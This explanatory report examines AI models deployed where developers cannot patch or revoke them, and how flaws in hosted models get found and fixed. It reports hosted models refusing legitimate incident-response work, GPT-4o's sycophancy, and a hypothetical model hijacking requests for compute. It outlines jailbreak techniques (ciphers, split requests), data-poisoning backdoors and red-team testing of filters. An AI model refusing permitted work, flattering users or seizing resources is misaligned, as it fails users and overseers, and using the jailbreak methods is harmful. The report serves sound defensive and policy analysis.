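# AI deployments that cannot receive safety patches, and how that should shape release decisions

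## Why some AI systems cannot be fixed after release

An AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training and a computer uses to turn requests into answers. Most people use a model over the internet. In this arrangement, called a hosted deployment, the file stays on servers run by the developer or a partner cloud company, and the developer can keep correcting the system for as long as it offers the service. Other customers hold the file themselves and run it in their own buildings, in a government cloud, on a phone, in a vehicle, or on an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection, where someone has to carry in any update). In many of these places, the developer cannot send a correction, watch for misuse or switch the model off.

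Suppose a developer offers one copy of a model to the public through a website and supplies another to a defence laboratory, where it runs on an air-gapped network. A researcher then finds that the model, which normally refuses to explain how to build a bomb, will explain it if the request is in Morse code. This is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) includes ciphers of this sort among its examples, and says that many current models resist most of the tricks it lists.

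The developer can start fixing the hosted copy the same afternoon. It can search its records for earlier uses of the trick, close the accounts of people who abused it, and add a filter that blocks Morse code before it reaches the model. The filter applies to every customer's next request, without any action on their part. Later, the developer may replace the weights so that the model refuses in Morse code as well as in English. If none of this works, it can take the model down.

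The developer has no records it can search for the laboratory's copy, and it may never learn whether anyone there has used the jailbreak. It can still write a filter and train new weights, but then it has to tell the laboratory, a courier has to bring in the files, the laboratory's staff have to test them, and someone with authority has to decide that the change is worth making. Until then, the jailbreak still works on that copy. A copy's exposure time is the time between the discovery of a flaw and its removal from that copy. It might be hours for the website, but for the laboratory it depends mostly on how quickly the laboratory acts.

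The U.S. government's use of Anthropic's model Claude shows how a developer can be unable to fix a deployed model directly. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly on the ground that the company might disable or alter its model during a military operation, and Anthropic sued. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that steers it towards human values and intentions, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only some of this protection. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor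 cannot block anything. The usage policy binds by contract alone. After the department deploys Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. To correct it, Anthropic must train a whole new model, which cloud providers and the department then test before operational use.

In a parallel case, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) had already said that the company could influence the department's use "only prior to operational deployment". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government offered nothing to rebut its evidence on this, and the court relied on that evidence.

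### The parts of a deployed system

The weights determine most of an AI system's behavior, and they can run on less hardware than their size suggests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. A working service needs several other parts besides the weights, and any of them can cause a problem.

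| Part | What it does | How it can be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn an input into an output | Harmful tendencies, dangerous capabilities, refusals that give way under pressure |
| Serving software | Loads the weights and passes requests through them | Ordinary security bugs |
| Instructions | Text that the operator places before each conversation to set the model's task and limits | Missing limits, or permissions that are too wide |
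| Filters | Block or change inputs and outputs | Gaps that a jailbreak gets through, or blocks on legitimate work |
| Monitoring | Records use and flags signs of misuse | Missed misuse, or warnings that nobody reads |
| User accounts | Tie requests to a person or organisation, so that the operator can cut off an abuser | Weak identity checks, stolen passwords |

Only the weights necessarily travel with a copy of the model. OpenAI called its document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems, and some of them would have to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own service. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it is copied with them, but filters, monitoring and accounts exist only where whoever runs the model has set them up. A careful customer may well do that properly, perhaps better than the developer would have, but the developer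 has no way to make sure of it.

### Three kinds of flaw

Some flaws in AI systems are ordinary software bugs. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the U.S. National Vulnerability Database, describes one in vLLM, a program for running language models. One of vLLM's security checks was an assertion, a type of statement that the programming language Python skips when it runs in optimised mode. On a server with that setting, an attacker could execute any code by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Version 0.22.0 of vLLM fixes the flaw. The fix is exact and requires no change to the model's weights, and a customer can install it without help from the model's developer. Until then, an air gap gives some protection, since the malicious model would first have to get inside the isolated network.

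Safeguards that people can bypass are harder to fix, because no known patch stops the bypasses for good. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train their models against known attacks while attackers look for new ones, and the success rate has fallen but is still not low. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) says more generally that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, and compares them with Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers have had to tolerate.

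The air gap is not the cause of every jailbreak that works behind it, since the hosted copy has the same weakness. But the developer of the hosted copy can block each new jailbreak as it appears and remove the people who use it. The isolated copy's defenses stay as they were on the day of delivery, while the published list of jailbreaks that work on it gets longer. However, only people with access to the isolated network can try them. That restriction may be worth more than a good filter in a vetted laboratory, but it is worth much less on a phone that anybody can buy.

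Other flaws lie in what the model has learned. It may flatter its users, or know enough to help a novice work towards a biological weapon. It may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted by slipping a few poisoned documents into the training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains why such flaws are much harder to repair than code. Programmers can find and change a faulty line of code and rebuild the program cheaply, but a model's weights have no readable line that corresponds to a behaviour. Quick remedies, such as more safety training or "unlearning" (trying to suppress a particular ability), are not robust, and a lasting repair would probably mean expensive retraining. Wrong facts are easier to fix; the paper notes that anyone with the weights can edit in a correction within minutes. The paper covers openly published models. A hosted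 model's weights are no easier to repair, but its developer can at least put a filter in front of the model while retraining it.

Flaws in the weights can also become apparent long after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two main reasons: tests before release cover only part of what people will do with a model, and users later discover ways to get more out of it, for instance by connecting it to other software tools. A model on an isolated server can therefore become more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

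### Late fixes, optional fixes and no fixes

"Unpatchable" covers situations that vary considerably in seriousness. The mildest is delay, where the developer has a fix and the customer wants it, but transport, testing and approval take time. Each replacement model for Claude Gov goes through this process. Both sides can estimate the delay and, with some effort, shorten it.

The problem is worse when the fix depends on the customer's consent. Bengio and colleagues note that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas the developer of a published model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer can likewise publish a filter but cannot force anyone to run it on their own machine. Some customers have good reason to refuse an update. New weights may change the model's behavior on every task, so a customer that spent months testing the old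 ones has to start again, and it may reasonably prefer a flaw it understands to an unfamiliar model. Users who mean harm will keep the old version because they want to exploit the flaw.

In the most extreme cases, a system can never receive a fix. The maker of a device may have built it without any way to update it, or may have gone out of business. Or the developer may not know who has copies of the model, as is normal when anyone can download it.

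Different parts of a single installation can show different degrees of patchability. A laboratory might update its serving software every month but leave the weights unchanged for two years. Asking which part of a system nobody can change, and for how long, is usually more informative than asking whether the whole system is patchable. Where a single label is useful, a deployment is unpatchable if the provider itself can neither deliver a fix nor end the model's use, even if the customer can do both.

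### Fixing and revoking

That definition includes both the power to fix a system, by removing or containing its flaw, and the power to revoke it, by ending a customer's ability to run the model at all. A provider can have one without the other. OpenAI distinguishes between them in its model card, warning that once the weights are released, attackers could retrain them for harm without OpenAI being able "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

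After release, a developer may be able to repair a model, stop it from running, do both, or do neither. If a model is sealed inside a device with a one-year licence, nobody can repair it, but the flawed copy will stop working when the licence expires. A company that downloads each new version from its vendor within a day gets every repair, but if it keeps the old file in a form it can run unaided, the vendor cannot stop it from using that file. By the court's account, the developer of Claude Gov can neither repair the model nor stop it. A hosted service normally allows both, though if a flaw has no known remedy, even a host may be able to do little except withdraw the model.

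Whether it is worse to lose the ability to update a system or the ability to revoke it depends on the flaw. A small update fixes the vLLM bug, so customers need a way to receive it, and revocation would be more drastic than necessary. For a dangerous capability that retraining might or might not remove, ending use may be the only complete solution, and a provider that has given up revocation no longer has that last resort. But sudden revocation can badly harm an organisation that has built its work around a model, which is why some customers want a copy that no vendor can switch off.

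Operators also have other reasons to run AI on their own systems or devices. Secrecy and control matter most to governments. In *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, Mitchell (2026) reports on a product that lets U.S. agencies train models on their own data in isolated systems and keep the resulting weights. Chain of Thought's *Why do some enterprises need to run AI on-premise?* (2026), a podcast explainer, describes businesses that cannot send patient records or financial data to an outside provider. Vehicles and robots often cannot wait for a distant server to reply.

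Hosted models sometimes refuse legitimate security work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Its staff first gave the evidence to hosted models, which refused to handle it because it contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, on a model they ran themselves, this time without sending the evidence to an outside provider. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model in reserve. A rule against releasing any model that its developer cannot later correct would have left the defenders without that self-hosted model.

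A developer can reasonably release a hosted model with some flaws unresolved, since it expects to learn how people use the system and then repair it. How far that reasoning applies to copies the developer cannot reach depends on whether they run in a vetted laboratory with its own security staff or on a million phones, and on whether the flaw is a bug with an exact fix or a capability that nobody knows how to remove. In each case, a developer or regulator has to decide what to require before release, given that nobody can count on correcting the model afterwards.

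## How flaws in hosted models are found and corrected

A developer that hosts its own model corrects a flaw in roughly six steps: its staff notice the flaw, reproduce it, build a fix, test the fix, deliver it, and check that it works and that no old copy of the model is still answering requests. OpenAI went through most of these steps in spring 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

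### The GPT-4o rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the following two days it monitored early usage and user feedback. The new version agreed with people too readily, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's instructions (its system prompt) to reduce the worst of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Counted from Sunday, the exposure time was about two days, although some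 users had had the flawed version since Thursday.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Its early explanation was that several changes had combined badly. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which it thought had weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. User feedback also helped to reveal the flaw a few days after release.

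The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the previous version and knew that it behaved acceptably. Rolling back does not help when every earlier version shares the flaw, as is often true of jailbreaks. The rollback also did not fix the newer model. OpenAI still had to revise its training methods, and it promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

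### From the first report to the last copy

To notice flaws, a provider needs records of requests and answers, and a way for outsiders to report what they find. O'Brien and colleagues, who adapted their advice from cybersecurity practice, also recommend retesting models periodically after release. Customers do not always welcome the record-keeping. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company required the model's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, at some commercial cost, so that it could study and respond to jailbreaks. Developers can also search for flaws themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent (software that clicks and types on a user's behalf) so that staff can patch them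 before criminals use them.

Reproducing a flaw can take longer than fixing it. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that staff could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that internal tests did not reproduce the problem. Three faults were responsible, each affecting different users at different times. One was a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments inside the company hid the bug from its engineers, who took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic gave much of the credit to users who had sent in specific, reproducible examples.

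A fix often has two parts, which O'Brien and colleagues call containment and remediation. If somebody is using a model to design a pathogen, closing the account contains the incident, and retraining the model not to help with such designs remediates it. Containment may have to happen at once, so somebody on duty needs the authority to order it. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to get itself more computing power. The security team shuts it down at about five in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's written plan allows it to.

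A fix can cause new problems, so the provider also needs a broad set of tests. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude Code to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a test from a wider set then showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

A provider can deliver a fix easily if it operates all the servers, but less easily if partners operate some of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in the late summer of 2025. According to the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, Anthropic fixed one of them, a request-routing fault, on 4 September. The fix was not complete on Google's cloud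 until 16 September and on Amazon's until 18 September. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), had marked the problem as resolved on 17 September, before the Amazon rollout was complete.

Even a hosted model can have copies that stay unfixed for two weeks after the first correction. To know when every copy is fixed, a provider needs a list of everywhere the model runs and everyone who holds the weights, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping. The provider also needs a way to make partners install the fix, either through technical controls or by contract.

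### From a single account to full shutdown

Most incidents do not require switching a model off. O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five groups, each of which depends on a different kind of control. A developer can combine measures from several groups.

| Measure | Examples | What the provider must have |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block a person or group; admit only an approved list | A reliable way to tell users apart |
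| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications | Control of the point where requests enter |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs; shorten the text that the model can handle at once; stop customers from retraining it; train out a dangerous ability | Control of the serving software and, for retraining, of the weights |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; cut off tools such as web browsing | Knowledge of who the customers are and what they are building |
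| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market; power off the servers; delete the model | Control of every copy |

Another of the paper's scenarios shows why the milder measures are useful. A company raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that people are using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company can respond without changing the weights. It restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and spends several months tracking down the culprits before it lifts the limit again.

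Shutting down a model is harder, and it gets harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a company will hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies rely on, especially if competitors would pick up its customers. They advise developers to include in their contracts the right to make corrections, and to agree in advance what critical customers will fall back on, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff.

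This assumes that the developer controls access to the model. The paper's abstract excludes openly published models, for which its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable", and the authors later make the same point about stolen copies. Their first recommendation, which they call a prerequisite for the rest, is that developers keep control of access. Where a partner company holds the weights, the authors want the developer to require that company to comply with corrections.

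### How quickly each kind of fix takes effect

Software can close an account automatically, and the closure takes effect at the next request. This stops one known abuser, who may return under another name. It also makes new jailbreaks harder to develop, because an attacker normally fails many times before succeeding. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse over several months. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, and OpenAI had exempted the testers from account bans. Towards the end, they set off so many warnings while developing a successful attack that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before completing it.

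Changing a model's instructions takes hours, as it did on the Sunday night of the GPT-4o case, but it is usually a stopgap because the model keeps the underlying tendency. Bugs in the surrounding software can be nearly as quick to fix. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the model itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A flaw in another of its agent products took four days to fix in June 2026, according to dates given by SecurityWeek.

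New filters tend to take longer because the developer has to train and test them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the U.S. government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The model had been offline for most of that time under a government order, so Anthropic was not making the repair under ordinary commercial pressure. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic considered the original bypass minor because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

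Developers have lacked an agreed way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock.

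Further training is generally the slowest remedy, since the developer has to test the whole model again. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year or so, though it could presumably have moved faster in an emergency. Rolling back takes about a day if the developer has kept a good earlier version, but it also undoes the newer version's other improvements.

### How well filters hold up

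*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of responding quickly to jailbreaks rather than trying to prevent them entirely. The researchers took six known attack methods, including ciphers and gradual escalation over a long conversation. For each method, they showed a defence one successful example and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests. The defence then adapted using these imitations and harmless queries.

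Researchers compared five defences. The best was a retrained input filter, a small model that checks each prompt before the main model receives it. Averaged over three main models, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the types it was trained on by 99.6%. For variants of those types that it had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%. In the cipher attack, for example, the filter was trained on a Caesar cipher or ASCII code and tested on Morse code. Without imitation attacks in the training data, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the full set was included. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

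These are good results from very little evidence, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers prepared the variants themselves, whereas real attackers would probe the new filter and adapt to it. They also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which requires records of the conversation. Peng and colleagues say the approach suits misuse that requires long or repeated use of a model, but may not be enough on its own where a single answer could cause great harm.

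Anthropic's filters have since been through a fuller cycle of attack and repair. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against an unprotected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation of filters reduced that to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Further attacks then showed that attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. The first filters missed the connection between inputs and outputs because they examined them separately.

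The second generation of Constitutional Classifiers examines prompts and responses together. A lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and a stronger filter examines the suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) reports about 1% extra compute and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of real traffic. Testers made 198,000 attempts in more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), still warns that attackers typically adapt. UK AISI supported that warning in February 2026, when it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

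### How often jailbreaks appear after launch

New models start out vulnerable to some old attacks. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tries its whole catalogue on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of the company's known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall is large, although the last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing it. 0DIN also sells security testing, so it has some interest in finding flaws.

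Other measurements also show that jailbreaking is becoming harder. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 published methods on 12 models from Meta and OpenAI, and the newer models generally resisted them better. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but its experts needed far more time for some models. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time needed rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher, described a case in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* in which the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He attributes such gains to engineering effort, because a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resists attack.

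*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. After running several hundred thousand prompts against the models, FAR.AI put the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness it found was to a type of attack for which other developers already had a working defence. A developer hosting one of the weaker models could add those defences to its service.

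### Whether weak patches are worth having

One could object, based on these findings, that a customer who never receives patches may not be losing much if skilled attackers can still break every system and each patch covers only the attacks its makers have thought of. The objection has some force because part of the improvement from one model to the next comes from training, so an isolated copy of a recent model has that part from the day of delivery. A customer who replaces the model every year might be safer than one who keeps an old model and patches its filters diligently.

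However, jailbreaks are only one kind of flaw. The fault in ChatGPT Agent had an exact fix, and OpenAI could remove the flattering version of GPT-4o completely. The weakness of jailbreak filters does not make it less harmful to go without such corrections.

An imperfect patch can still be useful against jailbreaks. Many would-be attackers copy published methods, and FAR.AI found that some of the successful ones used components anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. If a filter stops the known techniques, these people have to invent a new one, which is harder. On a hosted service they would have to do this while being monitored, with a fair chance of losing their accounts. On a copy that the developer cannot observe, they could make any number of attempts unless the customer was watching. Davies reports that openly published models were about 15 times easier to compromise than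 closed ones. The lack of filters and monitoring probably explains some of that gap, though developers of open models may also have invested less in safety training.

The objection is most persuasive when a single answer is enough to cause the harm. If a model gives someone a workable design for a pathogen, a filter added the next day cannot undo the disclosure, so a hosted service has little advantage over an isolated one. O'Brien and colleagues accept that containment has failed once such a design is circulating, but they still recommend restricting the model because the same jailbreak could give the next person a design too.

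## What the provider can see, change and stop in each kind of deployment

The provider of a hosted model operates the machines, keeps records of use, installs fixes and can shut down the service. When the model runs somewhere else, the provider may keep some of these powers and lose others. For example, a vendor can run every server in a customer's building without being able to read any prompts. It can also write updates that only the customer can install. Often there are two providers, a developer that trained the model and a cloud company that runs it, and one may keep a power that the other has given up.

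### Claude in customers' own buildings

In December 2026, Amazon began offering Claude inside customers' own data centres. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer provides the space and power, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, brings in and runs the processors, storage and networking. Each installation, which AWS calls an AI Factory, serves a single customer or a group that the customer chooses, such as the agencies in a national AI programme. Installation takes three to six months once the building is ready, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

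A customer who owns the building still has little control over the equipment. AWS says in its FAQ that only its own staff may operate an AI Factory. Each factory has a "parent Region", one of AWS's ordinary groups of data centres, and customers manage the factory through that Region's control panel. Management commands therefore travel over a link to the outside. Prompts and answers stay in the building unless the customer connects the factory to a service in the Region, such as storage.

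Because of this link, and because AWS runs the machines, fixes can reach an AI Factory without a courier. AWS says it can install firmware updates and bug fixes while the equipment keeps running. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that new Claude models arrive when AWS releases them in its Regions. Neither company has published a time limit for delivering a corrected model or a new filter. Amazon's ordinary cloud had the complete fix for the routing fault of September 2025 two weeks after Anthropic's first correction, which gives a rough idea of the delay to expect. AI Factories have no comparable record yet. Amazon names a Turkish bank, a Brazilian legal technology firm and the oil company Petrobras, but describes them only as "looking to" bring Claude on-premises.

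The provider can see much less of how people use the model. AWS says its staff cannot log in to the machines or read their memory, and Amazon says model developers have no access to customers' content. If a bank employee spent a week coaxing Claude into writing malware, Anthropic could not read the conversation and, by AWS's account, neither could the AWS engineers who maintain the server. Cornelißen found no independent check of this claim.

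A filter could still work under these conditions, because software can block a prompt without showing it to anybody. But AWS does not list the filters that run in an AI Factory or say whether their warnings would leave the building. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026), a guide for IT departments, advises customers to ask AWS which logs leave their premises and where they go.

AWS customers reach Claude through Bedrock, both in AWS's cloud and in AI Factories. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, and it does not share them with the models' developers. Customers in one programme are exempt until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will retain all of their traffic for automated checks, though it plans to let them provide the storage and hold the encryption keys. If this works, a provider could detect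 misuse in data that the customer stores and holds the keys to. AWS has not explained whether this arrangement will apply inside AI Factories.

The choice of models also depends on the customer's location. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and says Claude Fable is available in a limited number of regions. AWS also offers OpenAI's models in AI Factories, but its product page gives no separate terms for them, and Business Quarter notes that availability varies by geography. Restricting a model by region is a simple form of control before release, since the model does not have to be recalled from places where it was never deployed.

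AWS can probably end a customer's access to Claude in an AI Factory, because its staff operate everything the model needs. Cornelißen points out that the customer has no say if the terms of use change, the provider retires a model or a government bans its export. In June 2026, for example, a U.S. government order took Fable 5 offline.

Neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running an AI Factory without a connection, so it is less clear what would happen if the customer unplugged the management link. The provider can always end Claude's use if Claude stops soon after losing contact with the parent Region. If it keeps running, a customer could disconnect the link to keep using a withdrawn model, at least until something broke. The companies also do not say who owns the copy of the weights in the building or whether a customer could ever take it away. Amazon says only that AWS meets Anthropic's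 security requirements.

An AI Factory is thus on-premises and, from the descriptions available, patchable. The provider can still replace the model but sees much less of how people use it. This hurts safety, because the provider cannot fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. However, somebody usually finds the same jailbreak on a hosted copy, and the provider can then send the fix to the on-premises copy too.

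### What "sovereign" means

A sovereign cloud is computing infrastructure kept under one country's legal or operational control. Buyers want to know where their data is, which country's courts can demand it and who can access the machines. Those questions are largely separate from whether the provider can send a fix.

AWS GovCloud (US), for example, is a restricted part of AWS's cloud for U.S. government agencies and regulated businesses. AWS added Claude Fable 5.1 to it on 1 September 2026 (AWS, 2026). Customers did not have to transfer or install the new model themselves, because AWS operates the servers. For patching purposes, GovCloud is a hosted deployment open to fewer customers. The main risk is that a new version may reach GovCloud later than the public service, leaving the old version's flaws in use for longer.

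AWS also has a sovereign cloud for European customers. In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), an AWS-sponsored article by one of the company's technologists, AWS promises to keep data in Europe and run the service independently. AWS is still the supplier, though, and independent operation does not require an end to updates, because a team in Europe can install patches as easily as one in Seattle.

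Cornelißen separates two questions that the word "sovereign" tends to confuse: whether the vendor can see the customer's data, and whether the customer can carry on if the vendor is no longer willing or permitted to serve it. AI Factories keep the customer's data fairly well hidden from the vendor, but they leave the customer badly exposed if the vendor stops serving it. AWS and Anthropic are both American companies, so U.S. law applies to them wherever the servers are. A government that wants to be safe from a foreign shutdown therefore needs more than a local data centre.

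That stronger kind of sovereignty also removes the developer's last resort against a dangerous model, and a contract can do little about that once the connection is gone. A customer that only wants its data kept local does not need that kind of sovereignty, so a developer should find out which kind the customer wants before handing over a copy it cannot reach.

Google sells both kinds. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of the company's product for customers' own sites: a connected version, where Google manages the software and its updates, and an air-gapped version. Both can run Gemini, Google's family of models. Two ministries could each run Gemini on their own site and describe it as sovereign AI, but Google would update one copy over a network, while the other ministry's staff would update theirs from a hard drive.

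### Google's deadlines for air-gapped sites

An update for the air-gapped version starts on a computer with internet access. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, staff download the software there, copy it to a portable drive, carry the drive to the isolated site and load the files onto a machine inside. They then compute a checksum, a short string derived from the whole file, and compare it with the one Google supplied. If the two match, the file has almost certainly arrived intact, provided the reference checksum came from a trustworthy source.

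Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* sets deadlines for customers to install updates. They must install minor versions, which can add new features, within 60 days of publication and, at the latest, within 120 days, unless Google tells them otherwise. They must install patch versions, which mainly contain corrections, "as soon as possible", particularly if these include critical security fixes, but the policy gives no number of days.

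Updating the system requires two groups at the site. Infrastructure Operators, who look after the whole installation, apply the updates. Platform Administrators, who manage it for the organisation using it, have to set aside maintenance windows, when the system can be out of normal service. An operator who has the patch may still have to wait for an administrator to agree to an interruption. Only the operators can see the installed release number, so other staff have to ask them whether the site has a particular fix.

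Google supports each minor version for one year after publishing it. If it publishes a version on 1 January, a site should install it by 2 March and must install it by 1 May. A site that waits until 1 May has eight months of support left. After the year ends, some features get a grace period in which Google no longer patches the old version but keeps the software and documentation available so that customers can upgrade.

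Catching up is harder the further a site falls behind, because it has to install every minor version in turn, though it can skip patch versions. If only the newest minor version fixes a serious flaw and the site is three minor versions behind, its staff have to complete three upgrades to remove the flaw. Google reserves the right to ask customers to move to a newer version when it cannot repair an old one, though it describes this as rare.

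A site can therefore meet the 120-day deadline and still be exposed for longer than 120 days, because the count starts when Google publishes the update, while exposure starts when somebody discovers the flaw. Google may need weeks in between to write and test the repair. It has no connection through which to check that the site has met the deadline, and the only penalty the policy sets for missing it is the eventual loss of support.

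Even so, a written schedule is useful. The customer knows before buying how often its staff must make the journey with the hard drive, and a regulator or developer can ask for evidence that they made it. Without one, an installation can go unpatched for years because nobody has decided who is responsible for patching it.

The policy covers any generally available feature or service, so a generally available Gemini service should get the same year of support. But the policy does not mention Gemini's weights or filters, and supporting a service could mean fixing only the program that loads the model. The policy does not commit Google to supplying new weights or a new filter within a set time after someone finds a jailbreak. A buyer who thinks "security patches" include fixes for jailbreaks may be assuming more than Google has promised.

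The customer can do some of the monitoring that the provider cannot. Sambi describes gateway software that sits between users and the models on Google's on-premises systems, logs every request and enforces quotas. The customer's security staff could use the log to spot an insider probing the model, and a strict quota would slow that person down. Google would learn of the incident only if the customer chose to report it.

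Google's policy provides no way to switch off Gemini at an air-gapped site, and the software keeps working after support ends. A vendor could build in a way to disable the model, as with a Gemini appliance that loses its weights when it is powered off, but it has to do so before delivery.

### OpenAI's o3 on a classified supercomputer

Much less is publicly known about how government laboratories correct the models on their classified networks. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its supercomputer Venado was running o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers there share the machine with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, and planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages and making sure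 that safeguards against biological threats are effective.

The NNSA, the U.S. agency responsible for the three laboratories, published nearly the same announcement (NNSA, 2025). Neither version states whether OpenAI can see how researchers use the model, how a new version would reach the machine or whether the company can end access. Some of this may be in a contract that the public cannot read. Venado may have an update process, but the announcements don't show that OpenAI can correct o3 there as it corrects ChatGPT.

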